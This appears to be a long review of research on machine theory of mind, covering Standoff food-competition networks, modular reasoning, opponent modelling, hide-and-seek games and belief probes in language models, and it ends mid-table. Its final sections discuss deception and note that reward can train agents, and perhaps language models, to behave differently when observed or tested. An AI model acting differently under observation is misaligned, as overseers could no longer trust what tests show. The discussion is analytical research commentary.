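Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns" instead of learning to make or use accurate inferences. Two results support this well. Most networks trained in one condition without a rival could not reliably find the large treat in others, and networks trained with every kind of rival seem to have avoided boxes as if a rival were present when it was absent.

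The failure after training with a fully informed rival is weaker evidence. In every training trial, the rival knew where the large treat was and the right answer was the small one. A network could have learned that rivals go where they last saw the large treat, or just that the small treat is the right answer whenever a rival is present. The second rule is simpler, and nothing in training favoured the first because both fit every example.

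The training also gave the networks little evidence about how rivals behave. The input ends before the rival moves, so a network can learn where rivals go only from the correct answers. Those answers reveal the rival's destination only when the rival goes to the box with the large treat. In the four training sets with Ft, Ff, Fn or Nt rivals, the correct answers are the same as if there were no rival, so a network can answer correctly while ignoring the rival.

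Even in the combined set of Tt, Ff and Nn trials, no rival goes to a box because it saw the small treat there. To choose correctly in the Nf condition, a network would have to predict, without training examples, that a rival which knows only about the small treat will go for it. Unlike a chimpanzee, a network that starts with random weights has no earlier experience of hungry rivals. Michelson and colleagues later added some simple uninformed rivals to the training stages because a network would otherwise never have encountered a rival that lacked information.

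This also helps explain why ToMnet generalised better. Even without swaps, its training mazes contained many agents that had not yet seen the objects they wanted. The Standoff networks that trained with fully informed rivals had no comparable examples. A fairer test of generalisation would first show a network where uninformed rivals go in simple trials, then test it with misinformed rivals.

Michelson and colleagues also cite two benchmarks of reasoning about agents' goals, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, on which networks like ToMnet did not generalise to kinds of trial that differed from their training. On AGENT, a model with built-in knowledge of physical objects did generalise. It inferred an agent's goals by finding which goals would make the agent's actions sensible. Built-in assumptions can therefore supply some of what the training examples don't determine, but someone has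 to know which assumptions to build in.

The 2024 experiments tested only one type of network and scored only its final choice. A wrong choice could mean that the network lost track of a treat, misjudged what the rival had seen, or failed to predict where the rival would go. To separate these steps, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda divided the task among individually trainable modules in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025).

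### Variants that the experiments did not use

The 2022 paper describes several other versions of Standoff, but the 2024 experiments used none of them. In one version, several rivals each have their own wall, and only one rival competes. The basic task has a single rival, so a network can succeed by marking each event as seen or unseen. With several rivals, it has to track which rival saw which event, as chimpanzees did when the experimenters replaced one dominant with another.

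Another version rewards the subordinate for going to the same treat as the rival. The treat stays in place after the rival reaches it and becomes more valuable to the subordinate. A network that has learned to predict where the rival will go could keep that prediction and change only its response, while one that has learned when to take the small treat would have to start again.

In another version, the subordinate can see the rival's choice before making its own. It can then copy or avoid that choice without working out what the rival believes, so this version tests imitation more than reasoning about beliefs. Other rivals prefer the small treat or look for empty boxes, so the subordinate has to consider their preferences as well as what they have seen.

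## Which step of the reasoning fails to generalise?

The 2024 networks only picked a box, so their wrong choices could not show which step of the reasoning had failed. In their 2025 study, Michelson and colleagues gave each step its own module, which let them train a network to do one step while fixed rules did the rest.

### One trial, step by step

The modules form two matching chains, one for the subordinate's own reasoning and one for its simulation of the rival's. In one example trial, the wall blocks the rival's view while the small treat goes into box 4. The wall then disappears, and the rival sees the large treat go into box 3. Finally, the wall returns, and the large treat moves to box 1.

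| Step | Subordinate | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Treats: where does each treat appear at each time step? | Small in 4, large in 3, then large in 1 | The same |
| View: which time steps can this competitor see? | All of them | Only those with the large treat in 3 |
| Belief: where is each treat at the end? | Large in 1, small in 4 | Large in 3, no small treat |
| Choice: which box? | Box 1 | Box 3 |

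The rival's predicted choice is an input to the subordinate's choice. Here the rival is heading for box 3, so the subordinate can safely take the large treat from box 1. Another module detects whether a rival is present.

An early mistake in the reasoning about the rival can make the final answer wrong even if every later step works perfectly. If the view step wrongly indicated that the rival had seen everything, the belief step would give box 1 as the place where the rival thinks the large treat is. The choice step would then predict that the rival will go to box 1, and the subordinate would settle for the small treat.

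The rule for the belief step gives more weight to recent sightings. A sighting at time step t has weight e^(2t), so each step counts about 7.4 times as much as the one before. If the subordinate sees the large treat in box 3 at step 3 and in box 1 at step 5, box 1 gets

e¹⁰ / (e⁶ + e¹⁰) = 98%

of the weight. For the rival, the rule leaves out the steps when the wall is up, so box 3 gets all of it.

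With fixed rules at every step, the subordinate chose correctly in 100% of trials, so the steps are enough to solve the task. When a network replaces the rule at one step and the score drops, the network must have caused the drop, because the other steps are known to work.

### How one step learns from the final choice

The network in the replaced step never received the right output for that step. As in the 2024 experiments, the only training signal was the correct box. This works because all the rules are smooth functions, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in one step's output would affect the final choice. For a weight w in the rival's view step, the chain of effects is

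dL/dw = (dL/dc) × (dc/dr) × (dr/db) × (db/dv) × (dv/dw),

where L is the error in the final choice, c is the subordinate's choice, r is the rival's predicted choice, b is the rival's predicted belief and v is the rival's predicted view.

If any factor in this product is zero, the weight does not change. On a trial without a rival, the subordinate ignores the rival's predicted choice, so dc/dr is zero. The network therefore cannot learn anything about what a rival sees from such trials, however many it goes through.

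### Making one step random

Before training any networks, Michelson and colleagues replaced one module at a time with random outputs. They tested eight such versions on four sets of trials:

- **Solo**: there is no rival.
- **Informed**: the rival knows where both treats are.
- **ToM-Simple** (for theory of mind): the rival has missed either the large treat or both treats, and has seen no swaps.
- **ToM-Complex**: the rival has any other combination of beliefs, which includes every case of a false belief.

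Randomising the subordinate's own choice reduced accuracy to 20%, as expected with five boxes. Randomising the treat positions or the subordinate's beliefs reduced accuracy about as much. Randomising the rival's view, belief or choice did not reduce accuracy in Solo trials, but it did in the others.

With an informed rival, a random signal for the rival's presence led to the right treat half the time. A random signal for the rival's view did slightly better, because a simulated rival that sees only half of the time steps still often learns where the large treat is. The random view signal did worst in the ToM-Complex trials, where the subordinate needs to know exactly which events the rival missed.

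Michelson and colleagues conclude that the solution needs all its modules. This was almost certain from the start, because the rules give the information no other route to the final choice. Their finding about which trials depend on which step is more useful, because an agent can learn a step from a set of trials only if that step's output affects the score.

### Learning from limited experience

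Next, the researchers replaced single modules with small networks. In two further versions, they replaced the whole chain of either the subordinate or the rival. They used four cumulative training sets. The narrowest contained only Solo trials, and each of the others added the next set on the list, until the last contained every trial. A network could therefore train on Solo and Informed trials, for example, and then face rivals that had missed something.

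The researchers trained twenty networks for each setting, each on 4,000 batches of 1,024 examples, and kept the three with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the training set. They wanted to know whether a step carries over to new trials once a network has learned it, not how often training succeeds. The scores therefore describe the best-trained networks, and a typical run may have done worse. But the held-out trials were of the same kinds as those in training, so the selection did not favour networks that generalised well.

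| Step the network learned | How well it generalised |
|---|---|
| Where the treats appear, for the subordinate | Well, to every test set |
| What the subordinate itself can see | Well, to every test set |
| What the subordinate believes | Only 88% accuracy |
| Whether a rival is present | Learnable once training included informed rivals |
| Where the treats appear, for the rival | To ToM-Complex, after training that included ToM-Simple |
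| What the rival believes | To ToM-Complex, after training that included ToM-Simple |
| What the rival can see | Worst of all, with 40–52% accuracy on ToM-Complex |

When networks trained on every kind of trial, nearly all the steps reached more than 98% accuracy. The exception was a module named "perception-op", which appears to be the rival's view step. None of the twenty runs produced a network that fully mastered it on all four sets.

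In Michelson and colleagues' view, first-person steps generalise well and third-person steps do not. The table only partly supports this. The subordinate's own view is never blocked in these trials, so a network can get that step right by always giving the same answer. The subordinate's belief step generalised imperfectly, even though Solo trials contain the same patterns of swaps as the others. The researchers suspect that networks have trouble learning when fixed rules surround them, a difficulty unrelated to reasoning about other minds.

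The result for the rival's beliefs is more encouraging than the overall results. These networks had trained with rivals that were right and rivals that had missed a treat, but never with one that was wrong about where a treat was. They could handle mistaken rivals anyway, as long as a fixed rule supplied which events the rival had seen. Inferring a false belief from what the rival had seen was evidently not the main obstacle.

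### Simulation theory

A network that can learn a step from its own experience might be able to use the same step to predict its rival. Philosophers and psychologists have a similar idea about people, called simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, with the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides on a move, and predicts that the opponent will decide the same.

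Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the modern version of simulation theory in 1986 as an alternative to theory-theory, the view that people understand others through largely unspoken knowledge of how minds work. A person who simulates others needs much less of this knowledge because her own mind already works roughly as theirs do.

Defenders of simulation theory disagree about what makes something a simulation. Some require only that the imagined state resemble the real one. Susan Hurley argued that the same mechanism has to produce both, because a person could also use a theory to work out a state that resembles someone else's. There is some evidence that people reuse mechanisms this way. For example, after brain damage, patients who fail to notice the left half of what they see also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine.

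Heal described a hypothetical mind with two separate decision-making mechanisms that follow exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and one for imagined beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether such a mind would be simulating. The difference between one mechanism and two matters in a modular network because two separate modules each have to learn their task, while a single module that does both jobs can apply what it learns from one to the other.

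### Sharing steps between self and rival

Michelson and colleagues compared three arrangements for training matching modules together:

- **Split**: the subordinate's module and the rival's have separate weights.
- **Shared**: both use the same weights, which learn from both kinds of use.
- **Detached**: both use the same weights, but only the subordinate's own experience changes them.

The detached arrangement comes closest to simulation theory, because the network learns a skill only for its own use and then applies it to another agent. The researchers expected both kinds of sharing to improve generalisation.

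The researchers also anticipated that seeing every event would be a problem for the subordinate, because it would never have incomplete information, as its rival often does. In some versions, they therefore hid random time steps from it, raising the chance of hiding each step from zero to 50% over the first half of training. They masked each trial in five different ways, which gave the subordinate five sets of beliefs that could contradict one another. Another module combined these into one set, giving more weight to the more certain beliefs.

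If the five masks are independent, an event that lasts one time step has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of being hidden in all of them. The subordinate therefore still has enough information to choose well in most trials, even though each set of beliefs comes from an incomplete view.

Sharing weights helped very little. For the treat and belief steps, neither shared nor detached weights generalised better than split ones. For the choice step, and for all the steps combined, shared weights were only marginally better. No arrangement consistently did well on ToM-Complex. Masking noticeably improved the treat step when weights were shared, but it did not reliably help the other steps, and it sometimes kept networks from fully learning even the familiar trials.

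This is weak evidence against simulation theory as an account of how people understand each other, because the subordinate's own experience lacked much of what it needed to simulate the rival. In the unmasked versions, the subordinate always knows where both treats are, so it never has to choose when it knows only about the small treat or about neither, as an uninformed rival must.

Masking provides some of this experience but introduces a different mismatch. The rival assumes that nothing changes while it cannot see, whereas the best rule for the subordinate allowed for treats moving during hidden steps. Michelson and colleagues set the value for this uncertainty at 0.3, while the rival's value was zero. A subordinate that reasons well about its own gaps in observation will therefore be too cautious to be an accurate model of a rival that ignores such gaps.

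The view step poses a further problem for sharing. In the goggles experiment, chimpanzees could look through a lid themselves before judging whether a person could see through it. The subordinate in Standoff never stands behind the wall, so it has no experience of the wall blocking its own view that it could apply to the rival. Random masking hides events from it, but not because a wall is in the way.

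A better test would have the two competitors change places, so that the wall sometimes blocks the subordinate's view of the boxes. In 2024, Michelson and colleagues suggested reversing the roles. Their short summary of the modular project also lists role reversal among its approaches, but gives no scores for it.

### Did training give a reason to learn the rival's view?

Reliance on a visibility cue instead of the rival's perspective cannot explain the networks' low score on the rival's view. In Standoff, the wall is a visibility cue. The rule for the view step only checks whether the wall is up at each time step, without calculating lines of sight, and the solution that contains this rule scores 100%. A network that used this cue properly would therefore have succeeded.

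The networks had to learn that the wall affects what the rival sees, and the narrower training sets gave them little reason to. Solo trials teach nothing about the view step, since the rival's chain has no effect on the answer. In informed trials the answer does depend on that chain, but a network can get all of them right by always reporting that the rival has a clear view. A fully informed rival knows where the large treat is, so a simulated rival that sees everything will go to the same box.

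Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this kind of solution a reasoning shortcut. It can arise when a network supplies concepts to a fixed set of rules but learns only from the final answer. In one of their examples, a driving system must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still produces the right action every time. If the same network is then used in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. More data from the original task would not help, because the correct and incorrect concepts give the same answers on all of it.

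A view step that always reports a clear view would make the subordinate take the small treat from every rival. Six of the nine combinations of beliefs fall entirely within ToM-Complex. In the notation of the 2024 study, the small treat is right against Tf and Tn rivals, wrong against Ft, Ff and Fn rivals, and right in 34.5% of trials with Nf rivals. If these six were equally common, accuracy would be

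(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.345) / 6 = 39%.

This figure is close to the bottom of the networks' 40–52% range. It is only a rough guide, because the rest of ToM-Complex is Nt trials in which the rival saw a swap, where the small treat is also wrong, and because the real proportions are uneven. But it shows that networks could score about this well without learning anything about the wall.

The lack of a reason to learn cannot explain everything. In ToM-Simple trials, a network that always outputs that the rival has a clear view will choose the small treat when it should usually choose the large one. Training on these trials therefore penalises the shortcut, yet the view step still generalised poorly. Perhaps the networks found another shortcut that worked for rivals that had missed the large treat but not for rivals that had seen it and then missed a move. The network for the view step receives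 the wall's state at all five time steps at once, so its output for one time step could depend on the wall's state at another.

The trouble with the full training set suggests that the step was also just hard to learn in this design. Every kind of rival was present in that set, so there was plenty of reason to learn it. But the error has to pass back through the rival's belief, the rival's choice and the subordinate's choice before it reaches the view step, and the rules contain very steep functions. Michelson and colleagues used a curve of the form

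σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−90x))

to turn continuous values into something close to a yes or no. At x = 0.1 its value is already 0.9999. Raising x to 0.2 changes the value by about 0.0001, so the training procedure gets almost no indication of which way to adjust. Gentler curves made the early perceptual steps easier to learn but put a ceiling on the accuracy of the whole solution. Making the curve steeper over the course of training did not help either.

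Researchers could separate these explanations by training the view step directly on labels for whether the wall is up. Marconato and colleagues list concept labels like these among the remedies for reasoning shortcuts. If the step then generalised, the problem would lie in the original training signal, and otherwise in the network itself. Michelson and colleagues left out such labels because they wanted the subordinate to learn only from its own observations and choices. They also acknowledge that a module might fail to generalise even with a better signal, such as a rival that explained what it had believed.

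The choice of network may also have mattered. The modules were small feedforward networks, which process all five time steps at once and carry no memory from one step to the next. The belief network, for instance, had 35 inputs, 16 hidden units and six outputs. Michelson and colleagues think recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, or transformers would probably be better at generalising about sequences of events. Supervised learning on the final choice also rewards only beliefs about where the treats end up, so it did not train the networks to keep an accurate record of what the rival believed earlier in the trial.

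It is also unclear how far these results explain the failures of the 2024 networks, which learned the whole task at once. The researchers chose the steps in the modular solution and describe it as one of many possible solutions. A network without modules might choose a box directly from the pattern of walls and treats, without ever representing the rival's view separately. The modular study shows that one necessary piece of information was hard to learn from the final choice, even when everything else was correct. Researchers would have to examine the earlier networks' internal activity to find out whether those networks failed for the same reason.

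## What changes when the rival moves, learns or must be inferred?

In the food competition studies, the designers fixed both the rival's behaviour and its dominance. Labash and colleagues made the rival dominant through a penalty, and Michelson and colleagues did so through the position of the boxes. Other researchers have trained agents against rivals that move, adapt or have to be identified from their behaviour. Their results show which facts about a rival are worth learning when the contest doesn't depend mainly on what the rival has seen.

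### A race for food with limited vision

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents race to collect food on an 11 × 11 board. The sparse map has seven pieces spread out behind walls, and the dense map has five close together in the centre. The food and the agents start in the same places every time. Each piece is worth one point, split equally if both agents reach it at once. Neither agent is dominant, so two equally good players should each average half the food, which is 3.5 points on the sparse map and 2.5 on the dense one. Agents can see up to two squares away in one version and five in the other, but never through walls, so the rival is often out of view.

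Petran and Edelkamp compared a plain learner with one that has an extra module for predicting where the rival will eat next. The plain learner is a dueling Q-network, like the Tartu agent but without an LSTM. It trains for 30,000 episodes against a scripted "greedy" forager, which heads for the nearest food it believes is still there and gives up on a piece if it believes the learner is closer.

The module is a transformer that reads up to 50 of the learner's past observations and the changes between consecutive ones. A change can show, for example, that the rival has just walked out of view. The module outputs a heatmap that gives each of the 121 squares a probability of being the rival's next target. The Q-network receives this heatmap alongside the maps of walls and food.

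To produce the correct answers for training, a program works backwards through each finished episode. If the rival ate at square (x, y), that square is the answer for every step since the rival's previous meal. If it ate nothing more, the answer is the square where it ended up. The program then blurs the answer, giving each square (i, j) the weight

exp(−[(i − x)² + (j − y)²] / 2σ²).

With σ² = 0.5, the target square has a weight of 1, the squares next to it 0.37 and the diagonal ones 0.14, so a near miss is penalized less than a guess far from the target.

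Petran and Edelkamp had to pretrain the module on games between scripted foragers. Without pretraining, the early heatmaps were little better than noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely began using them later.

### When did predicting the rival's target help?

The researchers trained three networks from different random seeds for each configuration and tested each for 1,000 episodes against each of three rivals. The rivals were the greedy forager, a "simple" forager that picks a random piece of food and sticks with it until the food is gone, and a tracker that sees the whole board. Of the food it can reach before the learner, the tracker races to the piece nearest the learner and waits there.

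They also varied how far ahead the learner looked when updating its Q-values. One-step learning uses the next reward plus an estimate of everything after it. Three-step learning uses

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q,

where Q is the estimated value of the best action three steps later. Information about a distant piece of food therefore spreads back to earlier moves faster.

The table gives the module's advantage on the sparse map, in points per episode. For the "blank" columns, the researchers set the heatmap to zero during testing.

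| Rival | Vision | Three-step | Three-step, blank | One-step | One-step, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Simple forager | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Simple forager | 5 squares | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
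| Tracker | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

Both learners trained successfully with three-step learning. Against the greedy forager, the learner with the module got 95% to 99.9% of its fair share of the food, compared with 77% to 88% for the plain learner. Blanking the heatmap removed the advantage in five of the six comparisons, which suggests the learner was using the predictions.

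With one-step learning, the plain learner often trained badly. One of its runs with two-square vision collapsed and is not in the table. All three of its runs with five-square vision ended at less than half their fair share. The learner with the module never collapsed, and it kept much of its advantage when the heatmap was blank. In these cases, the module mainly made training more stable.

The module gave no clear advantage against the tracker once both learners had trained well. Petran and Edelkamp argue that the learner has to infer a forager's target, whereas the tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. On the dense map, the module's advantage was at most about a quarter of a point wherever the plain learner trained well. An agent that loses one race there can quickly turn to another piece of food.

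The policy had never faced the simple forager in training, but the module's advance training had included it. The result therefore shows that the policy can cope with a new rival, but doesn't show whether the module can predict one. Some differences are also uncertain because there were only three seeds. For example, the advantage of 0.31 against the simple forager has a standard deviation of 0.31.

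Memory may explain part of the benefit, because the heatmap draws on 50 past observations that the plain learner never receives. When the researchers gave both learners a map of estimated food and rival positions, the heatmap learner's advantage against the greedy forager with five-square vision fell from 0.96 to 0.04, averaged over the two learning rules. This was partly because the plain learner improved and partly because the heatmap learner got worse. With two-square vision, the advantage fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

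The blank heatmap is also an imperfect control, because it is unlike anything the Q-network received in training and may disrupt the network. Swapping in a heatmap from another episode would remove the relevant information while keeping the input realistic.

### A goal or a belief?

The module infers a goal, not where the rival thinks the food is, and its training discourages it from predicting some mistakes. Suppose the rival sets off for food at A, which the learner has already eaten out of the rival's sight. The rival finds nothing there, turns around and eats at B. The correct answer for the whole trip is B, so a module that predicted A would score badly, even while the rival was heading there. ToMnet, by contrast, had to predict an agent's next step even when the agent was heading for the wrong place.

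The foragers act on beliefs that can be false, because their vision is limited. A learner that kept track of what they had seen might predict them better, but Petran and Edelkamp did not test this. The rival's recent route may be enough to predict where it is going.

### Recognising a rival's strategy

An agent can also benefit from inferring its rival's strategy. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a network with an LSTM to play matching pennies. In each round, each player picks one of two pennies. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Random play wins half the time, but an agent can do better if its opponent is predictable.

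The network received only its own last choice and whether it had won, so nothing in its input identified the opponent. It trained against 310 programmed opponents from three families, with a new opponent every 150 rounds. The researchers then tested it on 193 opponents from five other families, some of which also learned from rewards. It adjusted to a change of opponent within about 20 rounds and did about as well as networks trained on a single family.

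A linear probe could identify the type of familiar opponent from the network's activity with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds. The researchers then changed that activity so that it indicated a different opponent:

s_new = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws).

Here s is the network's activity, W picks out the part that identifies the opponent, and ĉ is the value for the substitute opponent. After this edit, the agent's winnings fell to chance. The edit did not directly change the output that chooses a penny, so the agent must have been using the information about its opponent in later calculations.

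This is stronger evidence than the Tartu probes provided, but the edit could also have reduced winnings to chance level by disrupting the network in general. A stricter test would check whether the agent switched to the best strategy against the substituted opponent.

The agent needed to work out its opponent's rule, such as repeating a choice after a win. It did not need to track what the opponent knew, because the game has no hidden objects or events that only one player sees. For 129 of the 193 new opponents, the network's activity was close to its activity for a familiar opponent, so recognising familiar patterns of play may explain much of the agent's success.

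### Dominance that nobody designed

Agents can also develop dominance relationships by learning. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the program pairs the agents at random, and each plays either "hawk" (escalate) or "dove" (yield). An agent observes only which rival it has met. The table gives its reward.

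| | Rival plays dove | Rival plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

If the rival escalates (plays hawk) with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 5 − 15q from escalating and −2q from yielding (playing dove). Escalating is better when q is below 5/13, or about 38%. An agent should therefore yield to a rival that often escalates, but yielding rewards the rival for escalating. Small chance differences can thus grow into a stable relationship in which one agent always escalates and the other always yields.

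The 300 trained groups formed 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, almost all the hierarchies would have contained cycles, because only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies have none. An agent that learns to escalate against one rival probably becomes more likely to escalate against others, since the same network handles them all.

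Dominance relationships depended on agents recognising their rivals. The more often Rachum and colleagues replaced a rival's identity with a random number, the weaker the relationships became. The hierarchies could also pass to new agents. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced about 80% of the original relationships among themselves, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

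Chicken Coop agents have to know who a rival is, but not what it has seen. The chimpanzees that faced a replacement dominant in 2001 had to know both. Researchers could build a task that requires both by letting agents develop a hierarchy and then compete for food. The agents could then no longer tell directly from the reward whether the dominant had seen the food.

### When being seen is costly

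A rival's view matters more in games where the agent has to hide. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to avoid a scripted seeker in a simulated room with obstacles. The agent sees the room through a first-person camera. It gains 0.001 points for each step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker catches it. In the basic version, it gets no direct reward for staying out of sight. The seeker chases the agent when it can see it, and otherwise goes to where it last saw the agent.

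The researchers used a linear probe to test whether the agent's network contained information about whether the seeker could see the agent. They also ran the probe on untrained networks, a control that the Tartu study lacked.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Episodes survived to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75% | 64% | 45% |
| Slower hider | 81% | 69% | 1% |
| Faster hider | 78% | 60% | 34% |
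| Seeker that searches at random | 95% | 65% | 23% |
| Reward for staying out of sight | 95% | 66% | 19% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate weakness, such as lower speed, makes an agent learn more about its surroundings. The comparison with untrained networks gives only mixed support for this, since training added 18 points for the faster hider but 12 for the slower one. The hider rewarded directly for staying out of sight survived less often than the basic one, although the probe was much more accurate for it, so having the information did not guarantee success.

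A hider can evidently learn about visibility even without a direct reward for being hidden. But what it learns may rest on a simple cue, such as whether the seeker is in view and facing the hider. The researchers also did not test whether the hider accounted for the seeker's memory.

In *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026), both players hide and search. The pieces cannot capture each other. Each turn, a player scores the probability it assigned to the square the opponent's king actually occupied. Murphy trained a network on 10,000 games to predict which squares the opponent could see. Scripted agents that used this prediction to move their king out of view reduced their opponents' scores.

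A reinforcement-learning agent with the same network beat all the scripted agents. The agents that hid their king did slightly worse against it than similar agents that moved their king at random. Murphy suspects that hiding made the king's movements more predictable.

Predicting the opponent's view helped here, but the network learned to do it from labels that gave the true answer. The agents also used these predictions only to avoid being seen on the current turn, and did not calculate what the opponent remembered or believed.

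### Keeping track of what others know

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) presents SymmToM, a game in which agents do need to track each other's knowledge. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with a few pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can say one piece it knows, and only nearby agents can hear it. Agents earn rewards for learning new pieces and for telling others something new. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its base for a further reward, but it then forgets everything it learned from others.

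Every agent can see the whole grid, so it knows when two others have met, but it may be too far away to hear what they said. To choose what to say and whom to approach, it has to estimate what each of them now knows.

The researchers gave some agents a table of who knows what, updated by a written rule. Under this rule, an agent knows a piece of information if it started with that information or has heard it, unless the agent has since returned to its base and forgotten it. For conversations out of earshot, one version assumes that nobody said anything, and another assumes that each speaker said whatever would be most useful. In a third version, a small network learns to estimate what the speakers said. An "oracle" agent receives the true state of everyone's knowledge.

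The researchers trained each type nine times for 60,000 episodes. The table shows the average reward per agent with three agents on a 6 × 6 grid.

| Agent | 3 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 18 | 15 |
| Written rule, assumes nothing was said | 36 | 26 | 33 |
| Learned estimate of what was said | 41 | 20 | 15 |
| True knowledge supplied | 42 | 48 | 41 |
| Scripted strategy | 39 | 53 | 58 |

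Across all 12 combinations of grid size, agents and pieces, the oracle earned 127% more on average than the agent with no memory. Some of that gap reflects memory rather than reasoning about others, but even the best agent without supplied knowledge did worse than the oracle in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The learned estimate did worse than the simple assumption that nothing was said, also in 11 of 12. As in the modular version of Standoff, the agents struggled to learn from reward or final answers what others had seen or heard, even though the information would have helped them. They also had other difficulties, since a simple scripted strategy of meeting in the middle and sharing everything beat the oracle too when there were more pieces than agents.

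Sclar and colleagues also designed short tests in the style of the Sally-Anne test, and most agents failed most of them. The agents did better when tested on whether they could anticipate where another agent would go to find information, moving correctly in 69% to 76% of trials. But the agent with no memory scored 74%, so an agent could pass this test without keeping track of what anyone had heard.

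### Why a rival's movements can be enough

In SymmToM, conversations that an agent cannot hear affect what it should do next, and the speakers' movements do not reveal what they said. In the race for food, however, a rival that has seen some food walks towards it, so a learner can predict the rival's target by watching it move, without tracking what the rival has seen.

The capuchin monkeys in the 2003 food competition may have used their rival's movements to choose, since they stopped going for the hidden food first when they had a head start. The closed door in the chimpanzee experiments and the curtains in Standoff also prevent the subordinate from using these movements.

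Petran and Edelkamp's learner could face a similar test. The food would move either within the rival's view or outside it, and the learner would have to commit to a target before the rival took another step. A learner that relied only on the rival's movements would make the same choice in both cases.

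## What do the results say about language models and other trained systems?

### Exploiting ignorance and creating it

Competitive feeding tasks test the ability to tell who knows what, which is a precondition of deception, but they do not test deception itself. A deceiver's own behaviour leads someone else into error. In these tasks, an experimenter shuts a door or a program raises a wall to keep the dominant uninformed, and the subordinate only has to take advantage of what the dominant has missed.

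Functional deception is behaviour that misleads another individual and persists, through natural selection or learning, because it benefits the deceiver. When a predator approaches the nest, some plovers drag a wing as if it were broken, and the predator follows them away from the eggs. The display works whether or not the bird has any idea of what the predator believes. In the 1980s, the psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne defined tactical deception in primates in a similarly functional way, as using an ordinary act where another animal is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. In intentional deception, the deceiver aims to give someone a false belief, and so has to represent beliefs in some form.

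Everyday descriptions blur this distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for attributing beliefs and desires to any system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that people can usefully say a thermostat turns on the heating when it finds the room too cold, without any evidence that it has an inner life. Saying that a plover wants to fool a fox may be just as useful for predicting what the plover does, but that usefulness is equally weak evidence of an intention.

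Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that kept its rivals ignorant of some fruit by not looking at it until they had left. This was functional deception if looking away misled the others and similar behaviour had benefited the chimpanzee before. It was intentional deception only if the chimpanzee looked away to make them think there was nothing to find.

Researchers could test a simulated agent for functional deception by giving it a way to influence the rival, such as walking towards an empty box before going to the food. This detour is useful only if the rival can watch it and react. An agent that learned to make the detour when the rival's door was open, but not when it was shut, would be misleading the rival for reward. It might still have learned only that detours lead to more reward when the door is open.

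### What carries over from the grid world

The Tartu agent learned to take food hidden from the dominant and leave food the dominant could see. Reward alone can therefore produce a policy that acts differently under observation. The policy does not need to represent the observer's mind, because simply comparing positions and headings is enough.

This modest lesson applies beyond grid worlds. Van Duijn and colleagues mention research on whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaved differently in tests, this alone would not show that it represents what its testers know or want. It might have learned that certain features of a prompt go with certain rewards. The grid-world results show that such an explanation is possible, but they do not show that it is true of any particular language model, and they are not evidence about the intentions of deployed models.

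The lesson is hard to extend further. The Tartu agent's network is tiny even compared with the small language models, of around seven billion weights, used in most of the studies below. The agent learned one contest on an open board, and its reward depended directly on whether the dominant could see the food. A system without such a reward might never learn to respond to an observer, or might learn to do so differently.

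Language models are also trained very differently. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, much of which describes what people know and believe. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Little Red Riding Hood, who does not know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. Keeping track of what each character knows would help a network predict such stories, whereas the Tartu agent needed to track only whether the food was safe.

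### A character's belief and the true state

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such a record inside Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

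They applied the probes to the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues intervened while it answered questions, pushing the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that a probe associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on two-option questions about what a character believes. The last column gives the percentage of stories for which the model answered correctly in both versions.

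| Model | Change to activity | Character saw the event | Character missed the event | Both versions |
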